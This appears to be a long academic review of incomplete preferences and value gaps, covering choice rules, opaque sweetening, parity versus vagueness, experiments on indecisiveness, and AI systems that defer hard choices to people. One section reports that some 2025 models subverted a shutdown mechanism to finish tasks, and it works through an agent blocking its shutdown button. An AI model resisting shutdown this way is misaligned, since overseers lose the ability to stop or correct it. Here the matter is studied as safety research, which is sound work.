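The rules disagree only about D. A follower of Levi can say that anyone who chooses D should be able to name an exchange rate between deaths and evenness that supports it, and no such rate exists. Defenders of maximality answer that D needs no exchange rate, because no option on the menu is better. Oddly, we also can't work out the verdicts of Levi's rule by comparing options in pairs. It allows D when the only alternative is A+, and when the only alternative is B, but not when both are available.

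The set has to be convex for the rule to allow compromises. Benavoli and colleagues use a version that allows only options that are best on one of the listed functions. If we add an option worth (45, 45), their version excludes it, since A+ beats it on u₁ and B beats it on u₂. Levi's rule allows it, because it is best when both functions get equal weight. But as we saw, an option can tie with a better one under the extreme weightings, so if the set includes them, the rule could allow the worse option unless the agent removes dominated options first.

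With either rule, an agent can work through a long list in batches. It narrows the first batch, adds the remaining options to the next, and ends up with the same set as if it had compared everything at once. Benavoli and colleagues call this path independence and treat it as a minimal requirement of rationality. However, the agent has to carry forward every remaining option, because if it forgets A+ after picking B, it could still end up with A. In a separate dispute, Seamus Bradley argues in *Pick the sugar* that an agent with incomplete preferences can still be rational over a sequence of choices.

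Once the agent has narrowed its options, it can pick one of those that remain. Benavoli and colleagues note that many patterns in human choice fit a two-stage procedure in which people first find the undominated options and then apply a secondary criterion, often with some randomness.

Planning software can also work directly from an incomplete ordering. In *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives*, Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu (2025) compute strategies for games that involve chance and an opponent, where the players leave some outcomes unranked. A player who follows such a strategy reaches an undominated outcome with probability one, whatever the opponent does. They demonstrate the method on a drone-delivery example, using preferences the designer writes down in advance.

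### A gamble with better prizes

Agents that leave gaps open face a harder test under uncertainty. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, posed a puzzle that philosophers now call opaque sweetening. We can build a version of it by adding B+, worth (21, 61), and making an agent choose between two gambles on the same fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gamble | B (20, 60) | A (60, 20) | (40, 40) |
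| Improved gamble | A+ (61, 21) | B+ (21, 61) | (41, 41) |

The improved gamble has a higher expected score on both functions, so both choice rules select it. Another argument for it doesn't use averages. Because the coin is fair, swapping the two prizes in the plain gamble doesn't change its value. Compared with the swapped gamble, the improved gamble gives a better prize however the coin lands, with A+ instead of A on heads and B+ instead of B on tails.

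The argument against it starts from the original table. The agent gets A+ instead of B if the coin lands heads, and B+ instead of A if it lands tails, with a gap between the two prizes in each case. So the agent knows in advance that once it sees the coin, it won't prefer the prize from the improved gamble, and it seems strange to prefer that gamble now. The argument relies on Statewise Negative Dominance, the principle that one gamble is better than another only if it gives a better outcome in at least one state of the world.

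Most of the later replies favour the improved gamble. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) argues that people should compare gambles by stochastic dominance even when some outcomes are unranked, and *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) agrees that this gives the right result in Hare's case. Roughly, one gamble stochastically dominates another if its outcome is at least as likely to meet any given standard, and more likely to meet some. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) calls stochastic dominance one of the most widely accepted principles in decision theory and treats conflict with it as a strong reason to reject the statewise principle. It lists Hare among those who reject the statewise principle.

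This seems right, because the agent's preference can reasonably disappear when it sees the coin. The case for the improved gamble depended on A and B being equally likely. If the agent learns that the coin landed heads, it knows that the plain gamble would have given B.

However, stochastic dominance needs a careful definition. The usual one compares gambles one outcome at a time, by their chances of giving something at least as good as that outcome. Suppose the only possible outcomes are A, B, an excellent rule worth (60, 60) and a terrible one worth (0, 0). A coin toss between the excellent rule and the terrible one gives a 50% chance of something at least as good as A, and the same for B. So does a toss between A and B. The first toss also gives a 50% chance of the excellent rule, so the usual definition ranks it higher, even though its expected scores are only (30, 30). Comparing outcomes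 one at a time doesn't take into account that the second toss guarantees either A or B. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* credits Russell with showing that the usual definition goes wrong when the ordering is incomplete. We can repair it by also comparing the chances of reaching groups of outcomes, such as "A, B or anything better than either".

A weaker principle is a bigger problem for people who accept gaps. Under Negative Dominance, one gamble is better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. The improved gamble meets this condition, since A+ is better than A. Now suppose that an even toss between A and B has expected scores of (40, 40), and the certain option D has scores of (35, 35). Anyone who ranks gambles by their expected scores on both functions has to say that the toss is better than D. But Negative Dominance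 implies that it isn't, because neither A nor B is better than D.

*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* uses Negative Dominance to argue against gaps. Someone who wants to keep gaps could instead stop judging gambles by their expected scores. The argument from swapping prizes would still support the improved gamble, because it compares A+ with A and B+ with B and does not depend on a half chance of 20 and a half chance of 60 being worth 40. D would then remain a permissible alternative to the toss, but as we saw earlier, dropping expected scores means rejecting the multi-utility representation of preferences over lotteries. *Hard Choices Made Harder* presents a broader impossibility result, that no decision theory for people with such gaps can jointly satisfy a handful of constraints that each look plausible alone.

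### Designs that hand gaps to people

An agent that leaves a gap open can ask someone else to decide if it notices the gap. Wang suggests giving an agent several reward models that combine the same objectives with slightly different weights. If every model ranks the same option first, the agent prefers that option. If every model scores the options equally, the agent treats them as tied. If the models disagree, the agent flags a hard choice. Wang borrows the idea from Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who think that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. They compare the permissible rankings to members of a jury.

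Suppose three models give u₁ weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The first ranks B above A+ and the other two rank A+ above B, so the agent flags the pair. All three rank A+ above A, as they should. But they also rank A+ above D, giving A+ 37, 41 and 45 points and D 35 each time, although the target has a gap there. A jury with too narrow a range of weights therefore fills some gaps without flagging them. If we add models that use u₁ alone and u₂ alone, the agent flags every gap in the example. In a real application, though, an agent with such a wide range would also flag pairs that nobody finds hard, like Wang's choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Designers still have to decide which exchange rates are permissible, but this is a less demanding judgement than choosing a single one.

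Wang offers the ensemble as a conceptual proposal, hasn't tested it, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model. Engineers can't replace it with a simpler signal such as entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities across the options. An even split could come from a tie, a gap or ignorance. The ensemble could have the same weakness if engineers trained its members on different samples of data, because the members might disagree only where data were scarce. Wang therefore wants each member to represent a permissible set of weights, not a guess about the correct set.

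Some language models, however, do generate statements that a set of stated preferences leaves a pair of options unranked. Wang thinks such a model plays the role of a decision-maker by predicting text, and doubts that it weighs the options or has objectives of its own. Accurate labels might be enough for someone who only wants the system to flag unranked pairs. But Wang thinks they would be hard to get, because few people can reliably distinguish a gap in the ordering from a tie or from uncertainty when they label the training data.

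Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, also wants machines to recognise hard choices so that people can make them. She thinks the options in such choices are on a par, and that parity never makes it permissible to choose between them by flipping a coin. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, the interviewer suggested that machines would then go wrong only in hard cases. Chang compared the machines to well-meaning parents, who might choose a career, a city and a spouse for their child without choosing badly, but whose child would be living the parents' version of their life. She thinks people can instead give themselves a new reason for one option by committing to it.

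Her Parity Framework would build this kind of commitment into software. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project that uses simplified models. In its main example, a hiring system flags candidates who are on a par, and a committee decides which values matter most. The committee's decision then changes how the system handles later candidates. The team is also prototyping an app to guide people through personal choices. These are still plans and prototypes, with no published test results. Chang told Cherwell that the change would be expensive.

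Learning from each answer could also fill gaps that nobody has considered. Suppose the four options are job candidates, and the committee commits to A+ over B. If the system then discards every weight on u₁ below 0.4875, all the remaining weightings also rank A+ and A above D. The committee has closed those two gaps without discussing D. The system could avoid this by recording the answer for A+ and B only, but would then have to interrupt the committee more often.

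Benavoli and colleagues study a more formal version of deferral, a game in which a robot can carry out a proposal, keep the status quo, or defer to a human, who then approves the proposal or switches the robot off. The robot tries to satisfy her preferences but has to learn them from her choices. If it forces her to choose between options that she can't compare, she may choose differently each time. Benavoli and colleagues model her as drawing a new weight for every comparison. With weights that vary around 0.4875, she would sometimes choose A+ and sometimes B, and the robot would mistake this variation for error. They prove that a robot never defers to an error-prone human if it is certain of her utility. They propose letting her say that she can't compare the options, and having the robot learn several utilities.

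With several utilities, Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never dominated, whether or not the robot is uncertain, but this doesn't guarantee that the robot will defer. Suppose B is the status quo and the robot proposes A+. They assume that the human accepts a proposal only if it is better than the status quo, so deferring leads to B, worth (20, 60), while acting immediately leads to A+, worth (61, 21). Neither result dominates the other. They say that an undecided robot takes no action, which in this game means keeping B without asking anyone. A designer who wants people to decide such cases has to instruct the robot to ask, and has to let the human choose A+ even though it isn't better than B.

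Their experiments test only parts of this design. In 1,000 simulations with a single utility, only the robots that represented their uncertainty ever deferred. In a small artificial example, a learning model used 100 choices to recover the order of the scores on each of two hidden utilities, but not their sizes. The order is enough to find the undominated options, but Levi's rule also needs the sizes, because they affect which option wins under a given weighting.

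### Gaps that make an agent easier to shut down

Designers may also want to give an agent gaps that people's own values don't contain. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes this as a way to keep AI agents from resisting shutdown. As Benavoli and colleagues summarise the problem, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to remain unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause someone to press it. Thornley proved that, under standard assumptions, an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. Benavoli and colleagues cite tests in which several models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

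Suppose an agent collects coins until people shut it down. Thornley's agent prefers more coins to fewer when the shutdown time is the same, but it has no preference between outcomes with different shutdown times. It therefore has a gap between three coins with an early shutdown and eight coins with a late one. A tie wouldn't work, because if the agent considered these outcomes equally good, it would prefer nine coins with a late shutdown to three with an early one, and so would have a reason to interfere with the shutdown button.

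Gaps in the agent's preferences between guaranteed outcomes don't determine how it compares gambles, so Thornley adds the principle that if one action gives more coins for every possible shutdown time, the agent prefers it, even if the other makes a late shutdown more likely. Suppose that if the agent leaves the button alone, it has an even chance of an early shutdown with three coins or a late one with eight. It could spend one coin to block the button, which would cut the chance of an early shutdown to 10%. An agent that maximised expected coins would block the button, since this raises its average from 5.5 to 6.5. Thornley's agent would leave the button alone, because it then gets three coins rather than two if shutdown is early, and eight rather than seven if it is late. But if blocking cost nothing, the agent would have no preference and might block the button at random, so the proposal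 works best when resistance has at least a small cost.

*why not subagents*, a discussion on LessWrong, describes how an agent with this kind of gap would behave. It would reliably choose A+ over A, but choose at random between A+ and B and between A and B. Thornley and several co-authors trained small agents to behave like this in 2024. The agents collected coins on simple grids and could press a button that delayed their shutdown. The training reward shrank when an agent kept choosing the same shutdown time, so the best policy was to vary the time at random and collect as many coins as possible for each shutdown time. The agents learned to do both. Results from such small environments are weak evidence about a general-purpose system, which may find ways of resisting shutdown that its designers never included in training.

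Benavoli and colleagues prefer to rank shutdown explicitly. Their robot first compares actions by whether they comply with the human's shutdown instruction, and considers the task only when actions comply equally. They reject a fixed bonus for compliance because the gains from many tasks could eventually outweigh it. The ranking needs no gap in the ordering, but it depends on a clear instruction, and a robot trained on human preferences may not learn the priority correctly. They therefore suggest building the priority into the robot and letting it learn only the preferences about tasks.

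### When nobody has time to decide

Policymakers can take months to choose between liver rules, but a self-driving car or a trading algorithm may face many hard choices within seconds and can't hand them all to people. Benavoli and colleagues find a similar reason not to defer in their single-utility game. If consulting the human carries a penalty, a robot that is certain of her utility never defers, even when she is perfectly rational. An uncertain robot defers only if it expects consulting her to be worth the penalty.

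People could make some of these decisions in advance, such as how much later a car may arrive in order to give cyclists more room. But if their policy is precise enough to settle every case, they have completed the ordering themselves, and otherwise the car has to pick in the cases they left open. Even Chang can allow the car to pick, because she distinguishes what the options themselves permit from outside considerations such as saving time. Having only half a second to act gives a car a good reason to pick, and a hiring committee doesn't have that reason.

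Wang raises a further difficulty, the Resolution Problem. An AI agent might recognise a hard choice but be unable to resolve it through deliberation. People can do this by reconsidering their aims, but according to Wang, no known technology lets AI agents change their objectives in a comparable way. Some systems modify their own reward models, but under learning rules that humans designed for human purposes. An agent that can neither resolve a hard choice nor defer can only pick arbitrarily.

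This doesn't show that the agent needs a completion, since it can act by picking. It may even be better for a system that serves other people to lack this ability. If it deliberated and came to prefer A+ to B, it would add a comparison that the policymakers never made. Wang also worries that an agent able to revise its objectives could move away from human aims and become harder to understand, and adds that people may want to make some trade-offs themselves.

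Picking weakens the link between an agent's internal states and its actions. Wang suggests this matters if we want to hold AI agents accountable for their choices, though he notes that most philosophers seem sceptical that we can. The people who deploy the agent remain accountable either way. If a health service let software toss a coin between A+ and B, patients could reasonably ask why it hadn't consulted the policymakers, who had time to answer.

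## What a gap in a value ordering is: incomparability, parity or vagueness

Suppose the health service lets software toss a coin between rules A+ and B. If one rule is better and the policymakers haven't worked out which, the toss has an even chance of landing on the worse one. If neither is better, the toss can't select a worse rule, although it may still settle something that people should have settled themselves. So whether patients have a complaint depends partly on what a gap in the ordering is.

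### Ignorance

The simplest explanation is that one of the rules is better, or they are exactly equally good, but people can't tell which. Andersson and Herlitz (2022), in *Value Incommensurability*, cite the philosopher Donald Regan for the idea that ignorance may account for some supposed gaps. Suppose the correct weight on u₁ is 0.6, but people know only that it lies between 0.3 and 0.7. A is better than B, by 44 points to 36. But at 0.3, B would win by 48 to 32, so people can't rank the two, and they still can't if each of A's scores rises by a point. The small-improvement test therefore seems to reveal a gap, although the target has none.

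If gaps are ignorance, a completion can be mistaken. The transport company's weight of 0.3 selects B, which is worse than A+, even though it agrees with every comparison that people have managed to make. More evidence can help, since anyone who learned that the correct weight is above 0.5 could rank both A and A+ above B. If there is no time for that, people can act on an estimate. Someone who thinks 0.3 and 0.7 equally likely could use their average, 0.5, which puts A+ ahead of B by 41 to 40. (This assumes that a point of total score is worth the same under both weights.)

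Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, objects that people sometimes have nothing left to find out. Suppose you are choosing between lemon sorbet and apple pie, and all that matters is which tastes better to you right now. You try both, and neither tastes better. You add whipped cream to the pie, which improves it, but it still doesn't taste better than the sorbet, so the two weren't equally good either. You can hardly be ignorant of which tastes better to you, because your own judgement settles that, give or take a small error. If the error is a concern, you can add enough cream to make the improvement larger than the error.

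Liver policy isn't a matter of taste, and nobody's judgement settles it in this way. Chang says that in such cases we need only practical certainty, which is enough confidence to act on given what is at stake. For example, you can be practically certain that you switched off the kitchen lights without going back to check. She thinks people can also be practically certain that neither of two options is better and that they aren't equally good. But she accepts that higher stakes make practical certainty harder to reach, so her argument is weaker for a policy that affects thousands of deaths than for a choice of dessert.

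### Incomparability

According to Andersson and Herlitz, Joseph Raz held in 1986 that two options are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. He treated it as the mark of such a pair that a small improvement to one option does not make it better than the other. On his view, there is nothing more to say about how such options compare.

The policymakers then have no further reasons to decide between A+ and B. Neither choice contradicts a comparison, so the no-complaint argument applies in full. A printed ranking that puts either option above the other is still false.

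Raz thought that some gaps matter to the people who have them. He argued that part of being a good friend or spouse is refusing even to consider exchanging the relationship for money. If he is right, an AI system that priced an evening with someone's spouse at $400 would not only add a comparison but also treat the relationship as exchangeable for money, which that person believes it is not. Picking between two liver rules may be harmless, but it may be a poor way to handle gaps of this kind.

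The main difficulty is to explain how anyone can choose rationally between incomparable options. Raz, using the example of a pear and a banana, claimed that wanting the pear doesn't count as a reason when we compare the two, but can make choosing the pear rational once the comparison has failed. Chang replies that if the want is relevant, it should have counted from the start, and the pear may then be better. If it isn't relevant, she argues, bringing it in later changes the question.

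A defender of Raz could fall back on Sen's standard and say that a choice is rational as long as no available option is better. Chang thinks this confuses two meanings of "not worse". We may have compared the options and found none better than the one chosen, or we may have failed to compare them at all. She calls selection in the latter case "plumping" and doesn't count it as an exercise of reason. That would be troubling for a person choosing a career, but less so for a machine that has to do something, since plumping for an option can still be better than doing nothing.

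### Parity and the chaining argument

Chang's own explanation is that the options are comparable after all. In *The possibility of parity* (2002), she argues that besides being better, worse or equally good, one option can be "on a par" with another. Her chaining argument starts from the creativity of artists in different fields. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, sets it out roughly as follows:

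1. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they are not equally creative.
2. Mozart is more creative than Talentlessi, an awful sculptor, so Mozart and Talentlessi are comparable.
3. We can imagine a series of sculptors leading from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, each slightly more creative than the one before in a single respect.
4. If two very different artists are comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect can't make them incomparable.
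5. Mozart is therefore comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Since none of the usual three relations holds between them, some fourth relation must.

The scores from the liver example show what the fourth step rules out. B, at (20, 60), is better than a poor rule at (20, 20). Raising the poor rule's first score by one point, to (21, 20), creates a gap. If gaps are incomparability, that point has made a comparable pair incomparable, which Chang finds hard to believe. She can say instead that B has gone from being better than the poor rule to being on a par with it, and that the two were comparable throughout.

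Elson suspects that the chaining argument commits a sorites fallacy. Someone with £1 isn't rich, and an extra £1 never seems to make someone rich, but it doesn't follow that millionaires aren't rich. Each step seems safe because "rich" has a blurred boundary. If "comparable with Mozart" has one too, the fourth step would seem just as compelling even if it were false. If the boundary is sharp, as in the liver example, the fourth step simply denies what a defender of incomparability believes, so Chang needs a separate argument for it. Boot also rejects this step and concludes that Raz was right about what the small-improvement test shows. Elson says only that the chaining argument can't establish parity.

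Chang also describes parity directly, in terms of differences in value. If one essay is better than another, the difference between them has some size and favours the better one. If they are equally good, the difference is zero. If they are on a par, the difference has some size but favours neither. For example, two essays might both deserve a B, one because it is original but poorly developed and the other because it is well written but repeats what the class covered. They are similar in overall quality, but they are good in such different ways that it would be odd to call the difference zero.

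We can't capture this by giving each option a range of values. The range for A would run from 20 to 60 and the range for A+ from 21 to 61. These overlap almost completely, as do the ranges for A and B, even though A+ is better than A. Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* offers a proof that no representation by intervals allows for parity.

### Commitment as a source of reasons

Parity matters for completion because of Chang's account of how people should respond to it. In *Hard Choices*, she distinguishes reasons that the facts give us from reasons that we create through our own will. Suppose someone finds that a career in law and a career in philosophy are on a par for her. She can commit herself to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, much as people commit themselves to a child or a cause. This gives her an additional reason to become a philosopher, and she may then have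 most reason to do so. Someone else with the same options might commit to the financial security of law and have most reason to choose that, even though neither person has discovered anything that the other missed.

A commitment of this kind differs from a promise because it needs no second person and she can withdraw it a moment later. It also differs from finding evidence, because the deciding reason didn't exist until she created it. A careers adviser could not have discovered through research which option she had most reason to take. If an AI system chooses law for her because its designers set a weight at 0.6, the designers have made a decision that was hers to make, even though law was no worse than philosophy.

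Chang thinks people can rationally drift instead of committing, for example by studying law because it is the easiest path or because it will please their parents ("Law schools are populated with drifters"). Someone who lets a machine choose seems to be drifting too. If so, they can complain only about losing the chance to commit. A system would meet this complaint if it offered them the choice and applied a default only if they declined. The AI designs based on parity follow much the same idea.

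The account is harder to apply to liver policy. Chang calls commitment a solo activity, and a committee that votes seven to five for regional evenness has no single will to put behind it. Patients and hospitals will also rely on the result, which makes it more like a promise. Even for one person, commitment may not close every gap. Broome points out in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* that people have to weigh the values they create against their other values, and may still find that neither option is better.

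### Vagueness and the collapsing argument

Broome thinks a gap is just vagueness in the word "better". Suppose we compare a reddish orange with a range of colours from pure red to bluish purple. Some of these colours are definitely redder than the orange, some are definitely not, and for those in between there is no definite answer. Broome believes the same is true of "better".

He analyses vagueness by supervaluation. A vague word has many admissible sharpenings, or ways of making it precise, and a statement is definitely true if it is true on all of them. Suppose the sharpenings of "better" are the weightings that give u₁ a weight between 0.4 and 0.6. A+ is better than A on every one, so it is definitely better than A. It is better than B only when the weight on u₁ is above 0.4875, so it is neither definitely better than B nor definitely not better. Each weighting in the range is a completion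 that makes "better" precise without getting anything wrong, and none is more correct than the others. Using a weight of 0.1 would misuse the word.

His best-known argument uses what he calls the collapsing principle. Suppose Sartre's student compares staying with his mother to a range of journeys to join the Free French, from very dangerous to very safe. Suppose also that for some journeys in the middle, it is definitely false that either staying or leaving is better, and definitely false that they are equally good. Since "better" is vague, this band of journeys shouldn't have sharp edges. So there should be journeys slightly safer than these for which staying is definitely not better, but it is unclear whether leaving is.

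Broome finds such cases suspicious because the comparison favours leaving. According to the collapsing principle, if X is definitely not better than Y, but Y is not definitely not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. Leaving would then be definitely better, and the cases wouldn't be unclear. So the band can't have a blurred edge. Since it can't exist without one, Broome concludes that there is no band, only journeys for which it is indefinite which option is better.

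Elson, in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, replies that the principle leads to a contradiction whenever there is a borderline case. In the version Broome discusses, Elson prefers to holiday in large countries and has no other preference about size. China is large, Ireland isn't, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not better than France, but France might be better than Ireland. By the collapsing principle, France is then definitely better than Ireland, so it is definitely large. By the same reasoning, China is definitely better than France, so France is definitely not large.

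Broome accepts the counterexample, but he thinks that it depends on a contrived preference and that the principle may hold in ordinary cases. He now puts more weight on the fact that gaps seem to come in degrees. The safer the journey, the stronger the case for leaving, even before leaving becomes definitely better. Vagueness explains this easily, since leaving is better than staying on more sharpenings as the journey gets safer. If it were definitely false that either option is better, every journey in the band would seem to have the same standing.

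The vagueness view doesn't depend on the collapsing principle, and Elson defends it without any such principle in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*. Accepting vagueness also doesn't rule out other kinds of gap. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, describes a formal model that allows both.

In her chapter of *Value Incommensurability*, Chang raises a different objection, that stipulation can settle a vague case but not a hard comparison. If it is vague whether someone is tall, we can stipulate that anyone over six feet counts as tall, and the question is closed. But if a teacher can't say which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful and simply declares that Timmy's is, the question of how they compare is still open. This seems true of many hard choices, but stipulation doesn't always end debate about vague words either. When a country sets the age of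 adulthood at 18, it settles who may vote, but people can still argue about whether 18 was the right age.

### Permissible preferences

On Wlodek Rabinowicz's account, one option is better than another if we are required to prefer it, and if there is a gap between them, we are typically free to prefer either. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2022), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, therefore model values by the class of all permissible preference orderings. Rabinowicz's account inspired Wang's ensemble of reward models.

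This is close to a multi-utility representation. If we give each permissible ordering a utility function, "every permissible ordering ranks x at least as high as y" becomes "every function in the set gives x at least as high a score as y". The functions u₁ and u₂ could then represent the permissible orderings of two officials, one who cares only about deaths and one who cares only about evenness.

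But the value ordering doesn't determine which preferences are permissible. As we saw, the weightings with w strictly between 0 and 1 represent the same ordering as u₁ and u₂. If those weightings are the permissible preferences, an official must care at least a little about both values, so ignoring evenness is a mistake. For Rabinowicz, a completion is acceptable only if it is a permissible ordering, so a designer would need to know more than which options are better than which. Permissible preferences can also have gaps, which a single utility function can't represent. Andersson and Herlitz note that Rabinowicz's account allows 15 relations between two options once we include such preferences.

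Hájek and Rabinowicz use the share of permissible orderings to measure how close one option is to being better than another. If all 12 tie-free rankings of the four options are permissible, A+ ranks above B in eight of them and A ranks above B in four. A+ is therefore closer than A to being better than B, though there is a gap in both cases. This measure gives gaps the degrees that Broome wanted, and it does not rely on vagueness.

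Ranking options by the majority of permissible orderings can produce a cycle, so these shares do not always yield a completion. Suppose there are ten options and ten permissible orderings, each made by moving the top option of the previous one to the bottom. Each option ranks above the next in nine of the ten orderings, and the last ranks above the first in nine as well. Hájek and Rabinowicz accept that "almost better" can form cycles of this kind.

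Broome asks why a permissible set of preferences can't itself be circular. Rabinowicz answers that preferring x to y means favouring x more, and that "more" can't go in a circle. He can't argue from "better" having no cycles, because he defines "better" by what it is permissible to prefer. Broome replies that someone could still favour one option today and the other tomorrow, with each preference permissible when they hold it.

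### Whether choices can show which reading is right

All of these explanations fit someone who reliably chooses A+ over A but varies when choosing between B and either of them. The small-improvement test doesn't separate the explanations either, because it assumes that A+ is not better than B. If people are ignorant, A+ may well be better than B without their knowing it. If "better" is vague, it isn't definitely false that A+ is better than B. Only someone who has already rejected ignorance and vagueness can conclude from the test that none of the three usual relations holds.

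A menu of A, B and D looks more promising, but what people do with D would tell us more about which completions are admissible than about what a gap is. No weighting puts D first, so if the sharpenings of "better" are all weightings, D is definitely not the best option, even when neither A nor B is definitely better than it. D is also not the best if the gap is ignorance of which weighting is correct, or on Rabinowicz's view if only weightings are permissible. For Raz and Chang, D can be a perfectly good choice, since neither A nor B is better than it. But if careful people chose D, defenders of vagueness could account for this by adding sharpenings that judge an option by its lower score.

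The explanations also differ over someone who swaps A+ for B and later B for A. Every weighting puts A+ above B or B above A, so Broome would say that it is definite that at least one swap was wrong, even if there is no answer to which. Chang thinks that people may rationally make both swaps and end up worse off, and that hard choices give them that freedom. Watching people make such swaps wouldn't settle who is right, because both philosophers can agree that people make them.

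Experiments on preferences can test most directly whether a gap is due to ignorance. If people hesitate because they lack information, giving it to them should make them hesitate less, and well-informed people should tend to agree, though they might also agree because they share a culture. Hesitation that remains once people know every relevant fact would count against ignorance. A commitment would be harder to detect. Someone who has committed to evenness should turn down a slightly improved A+ that she might have taken before, but so should someone who has merely come to hold one of Rabinowicz's permissible preferences.

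### Which view of completion each reading supports

Vagueness most strongly supports the claim that any faithful completion will do, as long as "faithful" means admissible and not just order-preserving. Incomparability supports the claim for choices but not for rankings, because a ranking that puts A+ above B would be false. If "better" is vague, that ranking would be neither definitely true nor definitely false.

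Rabinowicz's account supports any completion that is a permissible preference. But the fact that I may prefer B doesn't mean a company may prefer it on my behalf, so critics can still ask who chose. Parity suits these critics best, because a completion then fills in a judgement that the person could have made by committing. It also suits people who want an agent to leave gaps open until the person has had a chance to commit.

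A gap that comes from ignorance doesn't fit any of the three views neatly. There is a correct completion, but preserving the known comparisons is not enough to find it. An agent should keep its options open while evidence is still coming in and then act on its best estimate, which may be wrong.

A designer will have to act before philosophers agree on what a gap is. If there is time, it makes sense to consult the people affected, because they might know something relevant or want to commit to one option. Consulting them does little harm if any choice would have been acceptable. If there is no time, the designer can defend a weight within the range that people find reasonable, unless the gap is due to ignorance, in which case that weight could still be wrong.

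## Whether people's preferences have gaps: the experimental evidence

If policymakers and patients rank every pair of options, their preferences have no gaps, and a designer only has to find out the ranking. Aumann and others doubted, on the basis of reflection, that people's preferences are complete. Economists began testing this in the 1980s, and their results depend a good deal on what they count as a sign of a gap.

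### What a choice can't show

A forced choice between A and B doesn't show whether someone has a tie or a gap. *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* (2005) makes the general point that whatever an indecisive person selects from a pair, someone with complete preferences could have selected too. Allowing "no preference" as an answer doesn't help much, because that answer fits a tie as well as a gap.

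Experimenters therefore look for other signs, such as the person saying they can't rank the pair, asking for a coin toss, or paying to postpone the choice. Each of these can also be explained without a gap in the person's preferences, and the experiment has to rule that explanation out.

### Asking people which pairs they can't rank

For *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) recruited 639 people online to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $14 if it wasn't a verb and $2 if it was. Another paid $9 if it wasn't and $11 if it was. Each person compared 25 gambles with each of these two. They could rank either gamble higher, say that they ranked both exactly the same, or say that they didn't know how they ranked them.

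To give people a reason to answer honestly, the experimenters told them that an algorithm would learn their tastes from these answers and then choose between two other gambles for them. The algorithm would ignore every pair marked "don't know", so someone who guessed at a pair she couldn't rank would risk giving it false information about her tastes.

About 39% of people used "don't know" at least once, for an average of 3.3 comparisons out of 50. Across the whole sample, it made up about 3% of answers, a far smaller share than the gaps in the four-option example. Only a few of the pairs included a gamble that paid more in both cases, so someone who ranked gambles only on that basis would have answered "don't know" almost every time. Most people evidently had a fairly definite exchange rate between the two payoffs. If the policymakers were like them, and accepted only weights on u₁ between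 0.45 and 0.52, they would rank A, A+ and B above D. Only two of the example's five gaps would remain, between B and each version of A.

People also seemed to distinguish gaps from ties. When Nielsen and Rigotti asked them to compare a gamble with itself, 93% called it a tie and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. The gambles that people couldn't rank against the $14 and $2 gamble were, on average, much less similar to it than the ones they said were tied with it.

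Ignorance of the odds explains little of this. Among people who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% reported a gap, compared with 36% of those who were sure. In two further groups of about 150 people each, the experimenters stated the exact probability, and 37% still reported a gap. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that the main source is imprecise taste for risk, which information about the event can't remove.

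However, people also say "don't know" when a question is hard to work out. In another group of 200, the experimenters hid some of the payoffs or wrote them as awkward formulas, and 76% said "don't know" at least once. Some people in the main experiment may also have had a preference they couldn't calculate. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) also object that the algorithm gave people no way to teach it that they would rather randomise than have either gamble.

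### What reversals add

Each person also compared the same pairs with only two answers allowed, one for each gamble. In 14% of the cases where someone had freely stated a strict preference, they now chose the other gamble. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals reveal gaps people aren't aware of. Ninety-five percent of people had at least one reversal, and 98% had a reversal or stated a gap.

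The 98% figure is weak evidence of gaps, because each person had about 45 opportunities for a reversal. If people with complete preferences had an independent 5% chance of slipping on each pair, about 90% of them would show at least one reversal. People did seem to slip. When one gamble paid more than another whatever the word turned out to be, they ranked it higher only 89% of the time.

The pattern of reversals is more informative. The pairs that some people said they couldn't rank were mostly the ones on which others reversed themselves, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two reference gambles. Gaps in people's preferences would produce this pattern, but so would complete preferences with some noise. People make mistakes most easily when two gambles are worth nearly the same to them, and they may also say "don't know" about those pairs.

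Forcing people to choose also made their answers less coherent. About 4.0% of forced choices broke transitivity, compared with 1.7% of freely stated strict preferences (3.3% if we count violations that involve ties). Gaps and ties can account for only some of the difference. Of the forced choices that broke transitivity, 29% involved a pair that the person had earlier tied or left unranked, but so did 22% of those that didn't.

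### Asking for a coin toss

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, offered people €15 for drawing a ball of their chosen colour from one of two urns. Urn B held 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Urn A's ratio was known and changed by five balls at a time over 21 decisions, from all red to all black. In each decision, people could choose an urn or tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case the urn was picked at random.

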